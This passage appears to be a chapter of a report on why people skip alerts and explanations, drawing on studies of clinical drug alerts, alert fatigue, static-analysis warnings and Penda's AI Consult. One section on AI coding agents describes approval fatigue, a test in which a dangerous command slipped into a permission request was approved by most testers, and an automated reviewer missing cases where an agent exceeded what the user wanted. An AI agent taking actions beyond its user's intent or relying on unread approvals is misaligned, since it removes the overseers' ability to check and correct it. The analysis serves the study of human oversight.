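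In the X-ray experiment, Kayser and colleagues found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four conditions, because the explanations improved some decisions and made others worse. A doctor who skipped all the explanations would have saved nearly five minutes over 40 cases, probably with little or no loss of accuracy.

Even a few seconds can be too long at a particular moment. A junior doctor can easily spare five minutes spread over a shift, but on a round has to read each seven-second explanation while the rest of the team is walking away. The doctor also can't tell before opening an explanation whether it will take seven seconds or a minute. People may therefore skip a panel that would be quick to read because they expect it to take longer.

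Time pressure may not be the main reason explanations go unread, since people often spend little time on them even when no deadline is apparent. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The paper describes no time limit, and the researchers expected participants to read most explanations, yet people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases.

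Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. The researchers later decided they had hidden it too well, but also noticed that the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer every time.

Across the study, people took about 46 percent less time over their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. They had little to gain from reading further, since they almost never changed an answer that matched the AI's (0.68 percent of cases). Final answers given in under two seconds were also correct more often than those that took more than 20 seconds (75 percent compared with 67 percent), perhaps because people spent longer on the harder cases.

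Paid online participants may want to finish quickly even without a deadline. But they had the same reason to hurry whether or not the AI agreed with them, so hurry alone cannot explain why they spent so much less time when it agreed.

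## How alert volume, repetition and false alarms reduce reading

People skip explanations when they expect to learn nothing new, an expectation based partly on past alerts. A doctor who has closed forty pointless warnings this week has little reason to read the next one. Researchers call this alert fatigue, a decline in response that they attribute to receiving many alerts, especially repeated or irrelevant ones. The term covers at least two processes, although "fatigue" suggests only tiredness.

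### Overload and learned disregard

One process is overload, where a clinician has more information to sort through than time or attention allows. When five reminders appear during a visit, the clinician may miss the important one. If overload is the cause, the clinician should respond better on days with fewer alerts.

The other is learned disregard. With experience, a clinician finds that a particular alert almost never matters and stops paying attention to it, even at quiet times. Removing other alerts would not quickly change this, because the clinician has formed an opinion about this one.

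Cybersecurity is an extreme case of alert overload. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day at a security operations center, of which staff ignore 62 percent. Spending two minutes on each alert would take about 128 hours a day, or 16 people working eight-hour shifts. At that volume, many alerts would go unread even if all of them were worthwhile and every analyst were well rested. Rastogi and colleagues take these figures from earlier work and do not define "ignored".

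A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system gave no effective alerts, so staff did not rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved". This is closer to learned disregard than to fatigue, because someone who has decided that a set of alerts is useless may no longer find them tiring.

### A test in primary care

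*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* tested the two explanations against each other using three and a half years of records from a network of clinics in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as overdue vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts. Because acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, most of the useful evidence comes from the reminders.

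Ancker and colleagues tested for overload by comparing clinicians. They expected clinicians with more work, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts to accept a smaller share of their alerts. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. They used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

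| Difference between clinicians | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median | Estimate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 30% lower acceptance for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 10% lower acceptance for each extra 5 percentage points |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | No significant effect |

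The 30 percent reduction is relative, but it is large enough that adding a reminder can lower the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance to 14 percent, the clinician accepts only 0.56 per visit, and patients get slightly less of the recommended care.

That calculation assumes that extra reminders lower acceptance, but low acceptance could also cause extra reminders. If a reminder returns until someone deals with it, clinicians who put it off will see more reminders and more repeats. One doctor might order a vaccine at the first visit, accepting one reminder out of one. Another might order it at the fourth visit, accepting one out of four, with three of the four being repeats. Both patients get the vaccine, but the second doctor's lower acceptance rate looks like alert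 fatigue.

The pattern in repeated reminders fits this possibility. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time had an 88 percent chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient, compared with 52 percent for those who had accepted it. Clinicians who overrode it again may have stopped reading the reminder, or may have remembered that the patient had already refused the vaccine.

Clinicians were 91 percent more likely to accept reminders for each extra drug alert per visit, which contradicts a simple overload account because drug alerts also take up attention. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, may be responsible. Unmeasured differences between clinicians could also explain part of the link between more reminders and lower acceptance.

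The lack of a workload effect is weak evidence that being busy doesn't matter. The number of visits per year mostly reflects how much a clinician worked for this network. A part-time doctor with a packed schedule every Tuesday would count as having a low workload.

Ancker and colleagues tested the other explanation, which they call desensitization, by following six new reminders from the month each one appeared. If clinicians gradually got used to a reminder, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened with only one of the six, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Patients who came in late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere, so the decline probably had nothing to do with the clinicians' attention.

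These six reminders suggest that novelty did not wear off, but they are weaker evidence about learned disregard in general. The typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. A clinician who had learned to dismiss all such reminders would have dismissed a new one from the start, so there would have been no early peak in acceptance. Acceptance can also hold steady while clinicians read less.

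Repetition, the most promising thing to reduce, fits both explanations. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a source of overload because each one adds to what the clinician has to sort through. But clinicians also learn from repeats that the alert contains nothing new. In an earlier randomized study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

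### What false alarms do to the value of reading

Both explanations depend partly on how often alerts are wrong, and a model that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the illness it is meant to detect. The model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80 percent, so it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and misses four. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves unflagged, is 90 percent, so it wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients.

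The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct:

16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14 percent

About six of every seven alerts are false, even though the model classifies nine out of ten healthy patients correctly. The model flags most ill patients, but healthy patients outnumber them by 49 to 1, so the one in ten healthy patients it misclassifies produce far more alerts.

This affects the decision rule described earlier, under which details are worth opening if p × V > c. For a doctor who would otherwise dismiss the alert, p, the chance that the details change the decision, is roughly

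p = positive predictive value × q

where q is the chance that reading the details of a correct alert would change what the doctor does. It is less than 1 because the doctor may already know about the problem. Suppose q is 1 in 10, and changing the decision saves an hour of later work. The table shows the longest reading time that would be worthwhile.

| Ill patients per 1,000 | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Longest worthwhile reading time |
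|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 16 | 9.8 | 62% | 223 s |
| 20 | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 51 s |
| 2 | 90% | 1.6 | 99.8 | 1.6% | 6 s |

An eight-second explanation is well worth reading in the first two rows but not in the third, which differs from the second only in how common the illness is. A model that works well in intensive care could therefore be installed unchanged on ordinary wards, where few patients have the illness, and its explanations would no longer be worth the time to read.

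Explanations are most useful when a doctor can't guess whether an alert is right, so the formula does not mean that they keep getting more useful as accuracy rises. If nearly every alert is correct, doctors will tend to follow them without reading, and the details help only by exposing the rare false one. An alert that is correct 14 percent of the time can still fall in the range where explanations help most if the explanation quickly separates the 16 ill patients from the 98 healthy ones.

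Doctors don't see this table, so they estimate an alert's accuracy from the alerts they have received, and a short run can mislead them. With a positive predictive value of 14 percent, the first ten alerts would all be false for about 22 percent of doctors, and some of those doctors might stop opening them.

People may also respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are correct, a tendency psychologists call probability matching. A doctor who responded to a random 14 percent of the alerts in the example would respond to about two of the 16 correct ones. To do better, the doctor would have to read at least some of the alert text to tell correct alerts from false ones.

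Clinicians tolerate more false alarms when the stakes are high. Some of the clinicians Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston thought that an alert for something as dangerous as sepsis should catch nearly every case, even if it also produced false positives. In the formula, a larger V offsets a smaller p. But one clinician doubted that the hospital's sepsis alert had ever led them to a new case.

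A member of a committee that approves alerts told Khan and Schnipper that the balance leaned toward the idea that "over alerting is better than under alerting". A missed case is visible and someone may have to answer for it, whereas an extra false alarm takes each doctor a few seconds. The false alarm may do more harm by making doctors less willing to read similar alerts. The hospital can estimate the number of false alarms in advance by running a new alert in "silent mode", which records when it would have fired without showing it to anyone.

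### Alerts without pop-ups at a Korean hospital

At a large hospital in Seoul, drug alerts appear as a line of text under the prescription while the doctor types it. Doctors do not have to close them, so any fatigue cannot come from dismissing pop-ups.

In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors for 18 months after the system's launch in 2016. The doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate turned upward at about month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Staff turnover cannot explain the increase, because the analysis included only doctors who had prescribed drugs in every month.

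Novelty should wear off within weeks, so its loss does not easily explain a rise after a year. Doctors may have slowly learned that the alerts seldom mattered. But the number of alerts also increased after the first year, so doctors may have been responding to the heavier load or to lower-quality new alerts. Cha and colleagues found no evidence of a major change to the alert rules but could not rule one out.

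*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers the same hospital's emergency department during the same 18 months, so it is not an independent test. There, 611 doctors overrode 63.8 percent of 102,887 alerts. At first sight, alert volume seems to matter, because residents received an average of 261 alerts each and overrode 64 percent, while senior faculty received an average of 17 and overrode 56 percent.

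In a comparison by specialty, however, alert volume made almost no difference to the override rate. The 41 emergency medicine doctors received an average of about 1,240 alerts each, nearly 14 times the average of 91 for the other 570 doctors who treated patients in the department. The emergency doctors overrode 64.0 percent of their alerts and the others 63.5 percent. The gap between residents and faculty may therefore have more to do with experience or with who makes the decisions than with alert volume.

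The patient's condition mattered more. Doctors overrode 57 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 percent for the least severely ill. Doctors treating the sickest patients were probably under more time pressure, yet they changed more orders, perhaps because a drug error could do those patients more harm. Doctors overrode 86 percent of alerts for patients with cuts and 49 percent for those with nausea or vomiting. These differences could arise even if doctors ignored the alert text, since some orders are more likely to change anyway.

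These override rates are lower than the 80 to 90 percent typical of drug-interaction pop-ups, but the comparison is not fair. The hospital's doctors do not click a response, so researchers infer an override when an order stays unchanged. About two-thirds of the emergency department's alerts concerned doses, and the text appears while the doctor is still filling in the order, so some apparent acceptances may be doctors correcting a half-finished entry. Reviewers checked the classifications against patients' charts and found them 95 percent accurate, but they could not tell from a chart whether the doctor changed the dose because of the alert.

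Other comparisons of alert volume have the same problem of cause and effect as the New York data. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Over three years, the 544 prescribers who received no more than 20 kidney alerts each overrode an average of 70 percent of them, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5 percent. But a doctor who decides to keep a patient on such a drug may trigger the alert at every renewal, so a single decision can produce both more alerts and more overrides.

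Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between alert volume and override rates across studies, and Bryant and colleagues found no correlation at their hospital, which had few alerts. The best evidence that volume affects reading time comes from the laboratory experiment described earlier, in which students who had seen many alerts closed later ones sooner.

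### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

Doctors tend to blame the number of alerts. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues surveyed staff at a private hospital in Sydney four years after it introduced pop-up drug alerts (*A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, 2020). Of the 33 doctors who answered the question about the number of alerts, 30 said there were too many, and 19 of those thought most should be removed. Only 36 of the hospital's 1,066 doctors took part, and doctors annoyed by the alerts probably had more reason to reply.

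The same doctors gave varied answers about reading.

| How often doctors said they read the alerts | Number of doctors |
|---|---|
| Always | 9 |
| Often | 4 |
| Sometimes | 10 |
| Rarely | 6 |
| Never | 4 |

At least seven of the doctors who complained about the number of alerts must also have said that they read them often or always, so a doctor can resent alerts and still read them. Another doctor said, "I scan them very quickly, but don't read them fully." By contrast, nearly all of the 60 nurses who responded wanted drug alerts, which the hospital's nurses did not receive, and most wanted even the minor ones.

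Soon after launch, this hospital limited the pop-ups to those classed as severe, but doctors were still complaining years later. The override rate also remained high at Bryant and colleagues' hospital after it tried to reduce alerts.

Override rates can fall after a hospital removes alerts even if staff read the remaining ones no more carefully and respond to them as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before the hospital dropped irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterward. The same drop would occur if pharmacists accepted seven of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they never accepted, because they would still accept seven, but out of 50.

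The children's hospital may not have removed exactly half of its alerts, and its pharmacists may have become more attentive. The overall rate combines any change in attention with the effect of removing the alerts that people were least likely to accept. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare how people responded to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

The same caution applies to a result from Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, which stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. Acceptance rose by 40 percent, from 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the orders that triggered an alert, but doctors still overrode the alerts on more than nine in ten of those orders. Even if the whole increase came from better attention, the number of alerts cannot have been the main reason for the overrides.

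Removing alerts still saves time, and some reminders work better in another form. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes an alert that told intensive-care nurses to turn their patients every two hours to prevent pressure injuries. The alert often interrupted nurses who had not finished recording their work. The hospital moved the reminder to the nurses' list of routine tasks, where they could also record each turn, and later switched the alert off. It also replaced alerts about sedation targets with a field in the admission orders, so staff set the target once.

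Another hospital asked its doctors which alerts bothered them most. According to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, they most disliked a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time, followed by a warning that the hospital would receive a lower payment for a prescription with seven or more drugs. The hospital removed two types of alert that were not critical to safety, including one that told doctors a drug was powerful but did not require them to act.

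The Boston hospital modified or retired few of its existing pop-ups, although committee members told Khan and Schnipper that they were reluctant to add more because there were already too many. Changing a pop-up could take months, as the request passed from committee to committee. A member of the information systems team admitted that the team had fallen behind on reviewing alerts after launch.

### Permission requests from AI coding agents

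Programmers now face a similar problem with AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops and asks for permission before certain actions. The request shows the command, and the user is supposed to read it and decide whether it is safe. The request works like an interruptive alert, except that users usually approve it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the rate at 97 percent and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

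A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because nearly all the requests may be safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In manual mode, 720 of them would have required the user's approval. A second AI system reviewed those 720 and rejected seven. If its judgments were right, a person who read every request with perfect care would have approved 99 percent of them.

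In the same data, so few requests were worth blocking that a user might stop reading them. Checking all 720 at five seconds each would take an hour and turn up seven actions worth blocking. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue after the rejection, so only three needed the user's attention.

Anthropic's announcement includes more direct evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the vendor was measuring.

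The catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits learned disregard, since all the earlier requests had presumably been harmless, but the testers may also have been tired or eager to finish. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than from exposure to earlier requests.

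Repetition during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving commands without reading them in their own work, or they may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. A programmer working on a company's live database might read more carefully.

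Claude Code users look harder at the agent's plans than at its individual permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But they fit the idea that people read when they are likely to want to change something.

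Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they receive. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

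Both companies now offer an automated reviewer that handles most requests without asking the user. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, although the company published this comparison to support making the reviewer the default. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewer than in manual mode. The few requests that remain are more likely to deserve attention, but neither company's announcement includes data on whether users read them more carefully.

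## Where the display sits and how much effort it takes to reach

The people who run the software can get a warning used more without making it rarer or more accurate. They can show it earlier, put it on the screen where users already work, require a response, or send it to someone else. They often make several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### The same warnings at two different times

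The widest gap comes from software work. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering warnings from Infer, a static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in program code without running it. At first, Infer checked Facebook's whole Android app every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, and the developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer check each proposed change and post its warnings in code review, where colleagues discuss a change before it goes into the product. Developers fixed more than 70 percent of those warnings.

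Twenty to thirty warnings is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. It wasn't due to a lower false alarm rate either, because the analysis was the same both times and the team put its false alarm rate at under 20 percent.

Besides the timing, the move to code review changed who received the warnings and which bugs they covered. In code review, a warning went to the person who had just written the code, whereas with the nightly list it could go to someone who had never worked on that part of the app. In code review, Infer also reported only new problems. A bug that has been in a working app for two years may look less urgent than one in unreleased code, and it is usually harder to fix. Facebook's developers mentioned the effort of switching from one problem to another and the difficulty of getting a warning to the right person.

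A separate list may still suit people whose job is to work through it. Facebook's security engineers have one for a second tool, Zoncolan, which also reports problems during code review. Staff act on more than 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports, but that figure combines reports from the list with those from code review.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, also found that advice could come too late. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to a large language model, which looks for mistakes and suggests corrections. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda then set the check to run when the clinician finishes one field,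 such as the diagnosis, and goes on to the next. Even this was too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

A check can also run too early. In one test version, when a clinician acknowledged a warning about an earlier step, the software checked the notes they were still writing. The unfinished notes could set off another warning, and acknowledging that one made the software check again.

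### When people will click for advice

Dutch GPs opened at most one in twenty notices when they had to click to see the advice, and the Sandia analysts rarely expanded the menu that held their chart. The click alone probably doesn't explain this, because clinicians at Penda clicked far more often in the first version of AI Consult, which gave no advice until they pressed a button and chose what they wanted feedback on.

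*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 46.8 percent of 78,366 consultations at Penda's 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Use grew over the three months. In September it ranged from about 41 to 81 percent across clinics and exceeded 60 percent at seven of them.

Part of the contrast with the Netherlands arises because the Dutch logs counted notices, of which one patient could set off several, while Penda counted consultations. The larger difference is probably that Penda's clinicians chose when to use the tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o et al., 2026) found that clinicians used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar. On the effort account, they clicked when they already thought the answer might change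 what they did. They also reduced the effort of reading by choosing the tool's summary over its full version, which they had almost completely abandoned by the end of the study.

CONCERN's icon falls between these designs, since its color gives doctors a hint about when the details might be worth a double-click. If a button gives no hint, clinicians won't use it to ask about a mistake they don't suspect. Penda wanted to catch those mistakes too, so it replaced the button with automatic checks.

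### Watching prescribers handle alerts

An alert can be in the middle of the screen and still take effort to understand. In *Prescribers' interactions with medication alerts at the point of prescribing*, Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2012) watched 30 prescribers (18 physicians, seven nurse practitioners and five clinical pharmacists) at a US veterans' hospital deal with 320 alerts while treating 146 patients. The observers spent about half a day with each prescriber.

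The alerts often lacked a clear explanation. In *9 Factors that Influence Prescribers' Response to Alerts at the Point-of-Care*, a presentation on the study, Russ reported that 21 of the 30 prescribers showed signs of confusion about why alerts had fired. One alert warned that a patient had two drugs of the same class, a group that includes cough medicines, but named only one of them. "I don't even know what that means," the doctor said. Some doctors got an explanation from a pharmacist in the room, and one pharmacist thought that doctors didn't know what to do with the alerts without such help.

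The alerts also came up at awkward points. The software checked for problems when the prescriber selected a drug and again when they signed the order. A nurse practitioner who ordered niacin and then pravastatin, two drugs for cholesterol, therefore saw the same interaction warning four times in about ten minutes. HospiMedica, in *electronic medical records pop ups can lead to alert fatigue*, adds that prescribers could not postpone an alert or reopen it after closing it, so they had to read it in the middle of an order or not at all.

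Sometimes the person who saw the alert could not fix the problem in the software. One doctor at a veterans' hospital ordered mycophenolate, which suppresses the immune system, and got a warning that the patient was already taking a similar drug. The doctor understood the alert but overrode it, because another veterans' hospital had prescribed the similar drug and the doctor could not cancel it, only tell the patient to stop taking it.

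Russ and colleagues did not vary the display, so they could identify obstacles but not measure how much reading each one prevents. Some of the 21 confused prescribers may also have been puzzled by only one alert. Still, the study shows that displaying a rationale is of little use if it leaves out what people need to know.

### A redesigned heart-failure alert

Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, tested a better alert against a commercial one in a randomized trial at 28 primary care clinics in a Colorado health system. Both versions recommended a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients whose hearts pumped weakly. Half the clinics got the commercial version, built largely to the software vendor's specifications, and the rest got one that the researchers had designed with clinicians and patients.

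| Feature | Commercial alert | Redesigned alert |
|---|---|---|
| When it appeared | On opening the patient's chart | On opening the patient's chart |
| Patients it covered | Those with a heart-failure diagnosis and a scan showing weak pumping | Those with either such a scan or a diagnosis that specified weak pumping |
| Information shown | Latest measurement of the heart's pumping | The same, plus recent blood pressure and pulse, the drug's benefit, cautions and a reference |
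| Ordering the drug | On a new screen, among other drugs, tests and follow-up visits | Inside the alert, at the usual starting doses |
| Closing it | Dismiss button, a reason, or the order screen | A response or an order, with no dismiss button |
| Easiest way out | Dismissing it | Accepting it, which prepared an order |
| After a response | No repeat for 90 days | Usually no repeat for that clinician and patient for 28 days |

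Clinicians did something other than dismiss the redesigned alert in 66 of 106 cases (62 percent), compared with 17 of 59 (29 percent) for the commercial one. They prescribed a beta-blocker after 15 of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones.

The first comparison is biased toward the redesigned alert. Trinkley and colleagues wanted to count the alerts that clinicians had considered, but the redesigned alert had no "dismiss" button, so clinicians who would have dismissed the commercial alert had to choose something else. Prescriptions are a better measure, and the researchers checked them against patients' charts, but the numbers are small. The researchers stopped the trial early because the commercial alert had changed nothing, and their statistical test treated each alert as independent even though they had randomized whole clinics.

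The alert's placement does not explain the 15 prescriptions, because both versions interrupted the clinician at the same moment. The versions differed in content, the number of screens between reading and ordering, the default, the ways to close the alert and the choice of patients. Any of these differences could have produced the prescriptions, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

Making "accept" the easiest way to close the alert also led two more clinicians to order the drug by accident. The pharmacy processed both prescriptions, but neither patient picked them up. These 2 unintended orders, out of 17 in total, are not included in Trinkley and colleagues' count of 15. Removing the default might prevent such mistakes, but the researchers feared that it would also make the alert less effective. Russ led a simulation of other redesigned alerts in which prescribers made similar mistakes,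 sometimes canceling a drug when they thought they were ordering it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Electronic Medication Alerts Designed to Reduce Prescribing Errors*.

The redesigned heart-failure alert had much more text than the commercial one, yet most of the 21 clinicians interviewed preferred it. They wanted the blood pressure and pulse, which they needed to judge the recommendation. Without them, a clinician has to leave the alert and search the record, which can take longer than reading a few extra lines. One clinician, however, was more inclined to read the short version because the longer one "vomited on me". Six of the 15 clinicians who had received the redesigned alert remembered it, compared with none of the six who had received the commercial one. The interviewer had led the redesign, which may have made some clinicians kinder about it.

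### Pop-ups and quiet notices

*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* describes alerts at seven cancer clinics that appeared as both pop-ups and quiet notices. One alert reminded clinic staff to ask patients about smoking. A second, at five of the clinics, prompted the doctor to discuss treatment. The pop-up opened with the patient's chart. If someone postponed it, it came back after ten minutes or when anyone reopened the chart.

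Staff confirmed doing the smoking assessment in 2,817 of 5,121 visits (55 percent), and about 85 percent of those confirmations came through the pop-up. That figure is a share of completed alerts, not the rate at which staff responded to pop-ups. Staff also saw the pop-up first, when they opened the chart, and those who answered it then had no reason to look for the notice. The suicide-screening trial gives stronger evidence that interruption gets more response, because it randomly assigned the two forms. Clinicians decided to screen after 42 percent of interruptive alerts and 4 percent of non-interruptive ones.

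Postponing the tobacco pop-ups saved no time.

| Alert | Average time per visit when completed | Average time per visit when postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking assessment | 53 s | 52 s |
| Treatment discussion | 50 s | 67 s |

The times for postponed alerts are totals for the visit, so they include the times the pop-up reappeared. On average, the assessment alert fired 2.7 times for each completion and the treatment alert 2.1 times. A clinician who clicks "defer" probably expects to save most of a minute, but the repeated alerts take up that time later in the visit. However, the postponed alerts and those answered at once came from different visits, and clinicians may have postponed the alert mostly in the complicated ones. The averages therefore don't prove that the same clinician would have finished sooner by answering at once.

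Staff can also answer a pop-up without doing the task. They confirmed the assessment in 55 percent of visits but recorded its results in only 32 percent. At some clinics, patient navigators (staff who guide patients through their care) handled the recording. The staff who received the alert there regarded the task as someone else's, and they tended to skip the assessment and confirm it anyway.

The kind of visit mattered even more. Although the pop-up was equally hard to miss in all visits, staff confirmed the assessment in 63 percent of those where physicians considered it part of routine care, such as a first consultation, but in only 3.5 percent of others, such as visits for a laboratory test. Doctors answered the second alert without postponing it in 87 percent of visits but referred only 2 percent of patients to the smoking cessation clinic, partly because few were ready to quit.

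### Required and optional advice in AI Consult

The second version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025, uses both kinds of display. After each check, the clinician sees one of three colors. A green checkmark means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red result is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The model also supplies a reason for the color and an action to consider. The green checkmark saves time, because clinicians using an earlier design without it waited to see whether a warning would appear.

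Clinicians do open some optional advice. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinician Vyonne Njeri recalls seeing a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow box suggested checking the heart. Njeri listened, heard a murmur and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. Most drug alerts are helpful much less often, which may be why a busy clinician still looks at these recommendations.

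Penda randomly divided the staff of each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared the 57 clinicians who had the tool with the 49 who did not. The first group saw 20,589 patients and the second saw 18,990. For the second group, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The main measure of engagement was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the notes still had a red result at the end. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check should return yellow or green. The measure cannot distinguish a clinician who never read the warning from one who read it and disagreed.

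At first, clinicians with the tool left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red, about the same as those who saw no warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent in the group with the tool and stayed at 40 percent in the group that saw no warnings.

Some of the required pop-ups failed to appear properly in the first weeks, so the slow start does not prove that they are useless. During that period, an infant with low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the baby's breathing. Penda was not yet recording acknowledgments, so nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. The later improvement can't be credited to the display alone, because the repairs, the coaching and the rankings came close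 together.

Independent physicians reviewed visit records from the main study period without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4 percent and could have been due to chance. Some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping, because the physicians were judging notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Patients' reports showed no clear difference, with 3.8 percent still unwell after about a week in one group and 4.3 percent in the other.

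A later randomized trial at Penda had similar results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analyzed data from 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool but was compatible with no effect. Correct antibiotic use did not differ measurably. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

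The trial also shows what clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts, which they had to view before continuing.

| Response to the advice | Alerts | Responses the expert panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed in part | 573 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 |

Clinicians followed at least part of the advice after 77 percent of the alerts, which is far above the usual acceptance of drug-interaction pop-ups. The advice was also unusually good, since the panel rated 92 percent of it safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians rejected 232 recommendations, and the panel agreed with only 18 of those rejections. Some clinicians may have acknowledged the pop-up without reading it. Others may have read it and disagreed, or known something about the patient that was not in the notes.

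The tool lengthened visits in the first study but not in the trial. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees five patients an hour, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add up to 17 minutes. Most of the difference was in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time on the advice. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The studies may have timed visits differently. Penda also pushed clinicians to respond to the tool in the first study, whereas the trial added no incentives, so clinicians in the trial may have spent less time on it.

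### When a forced display is worth the interruption

A pop-up takes time from everyone who receives it, including those who already know about the problem, while an optional notice takes time mainly from those who open it. However, most people may never open an optional notice. The better choice depends largely on how often the alert is correct.

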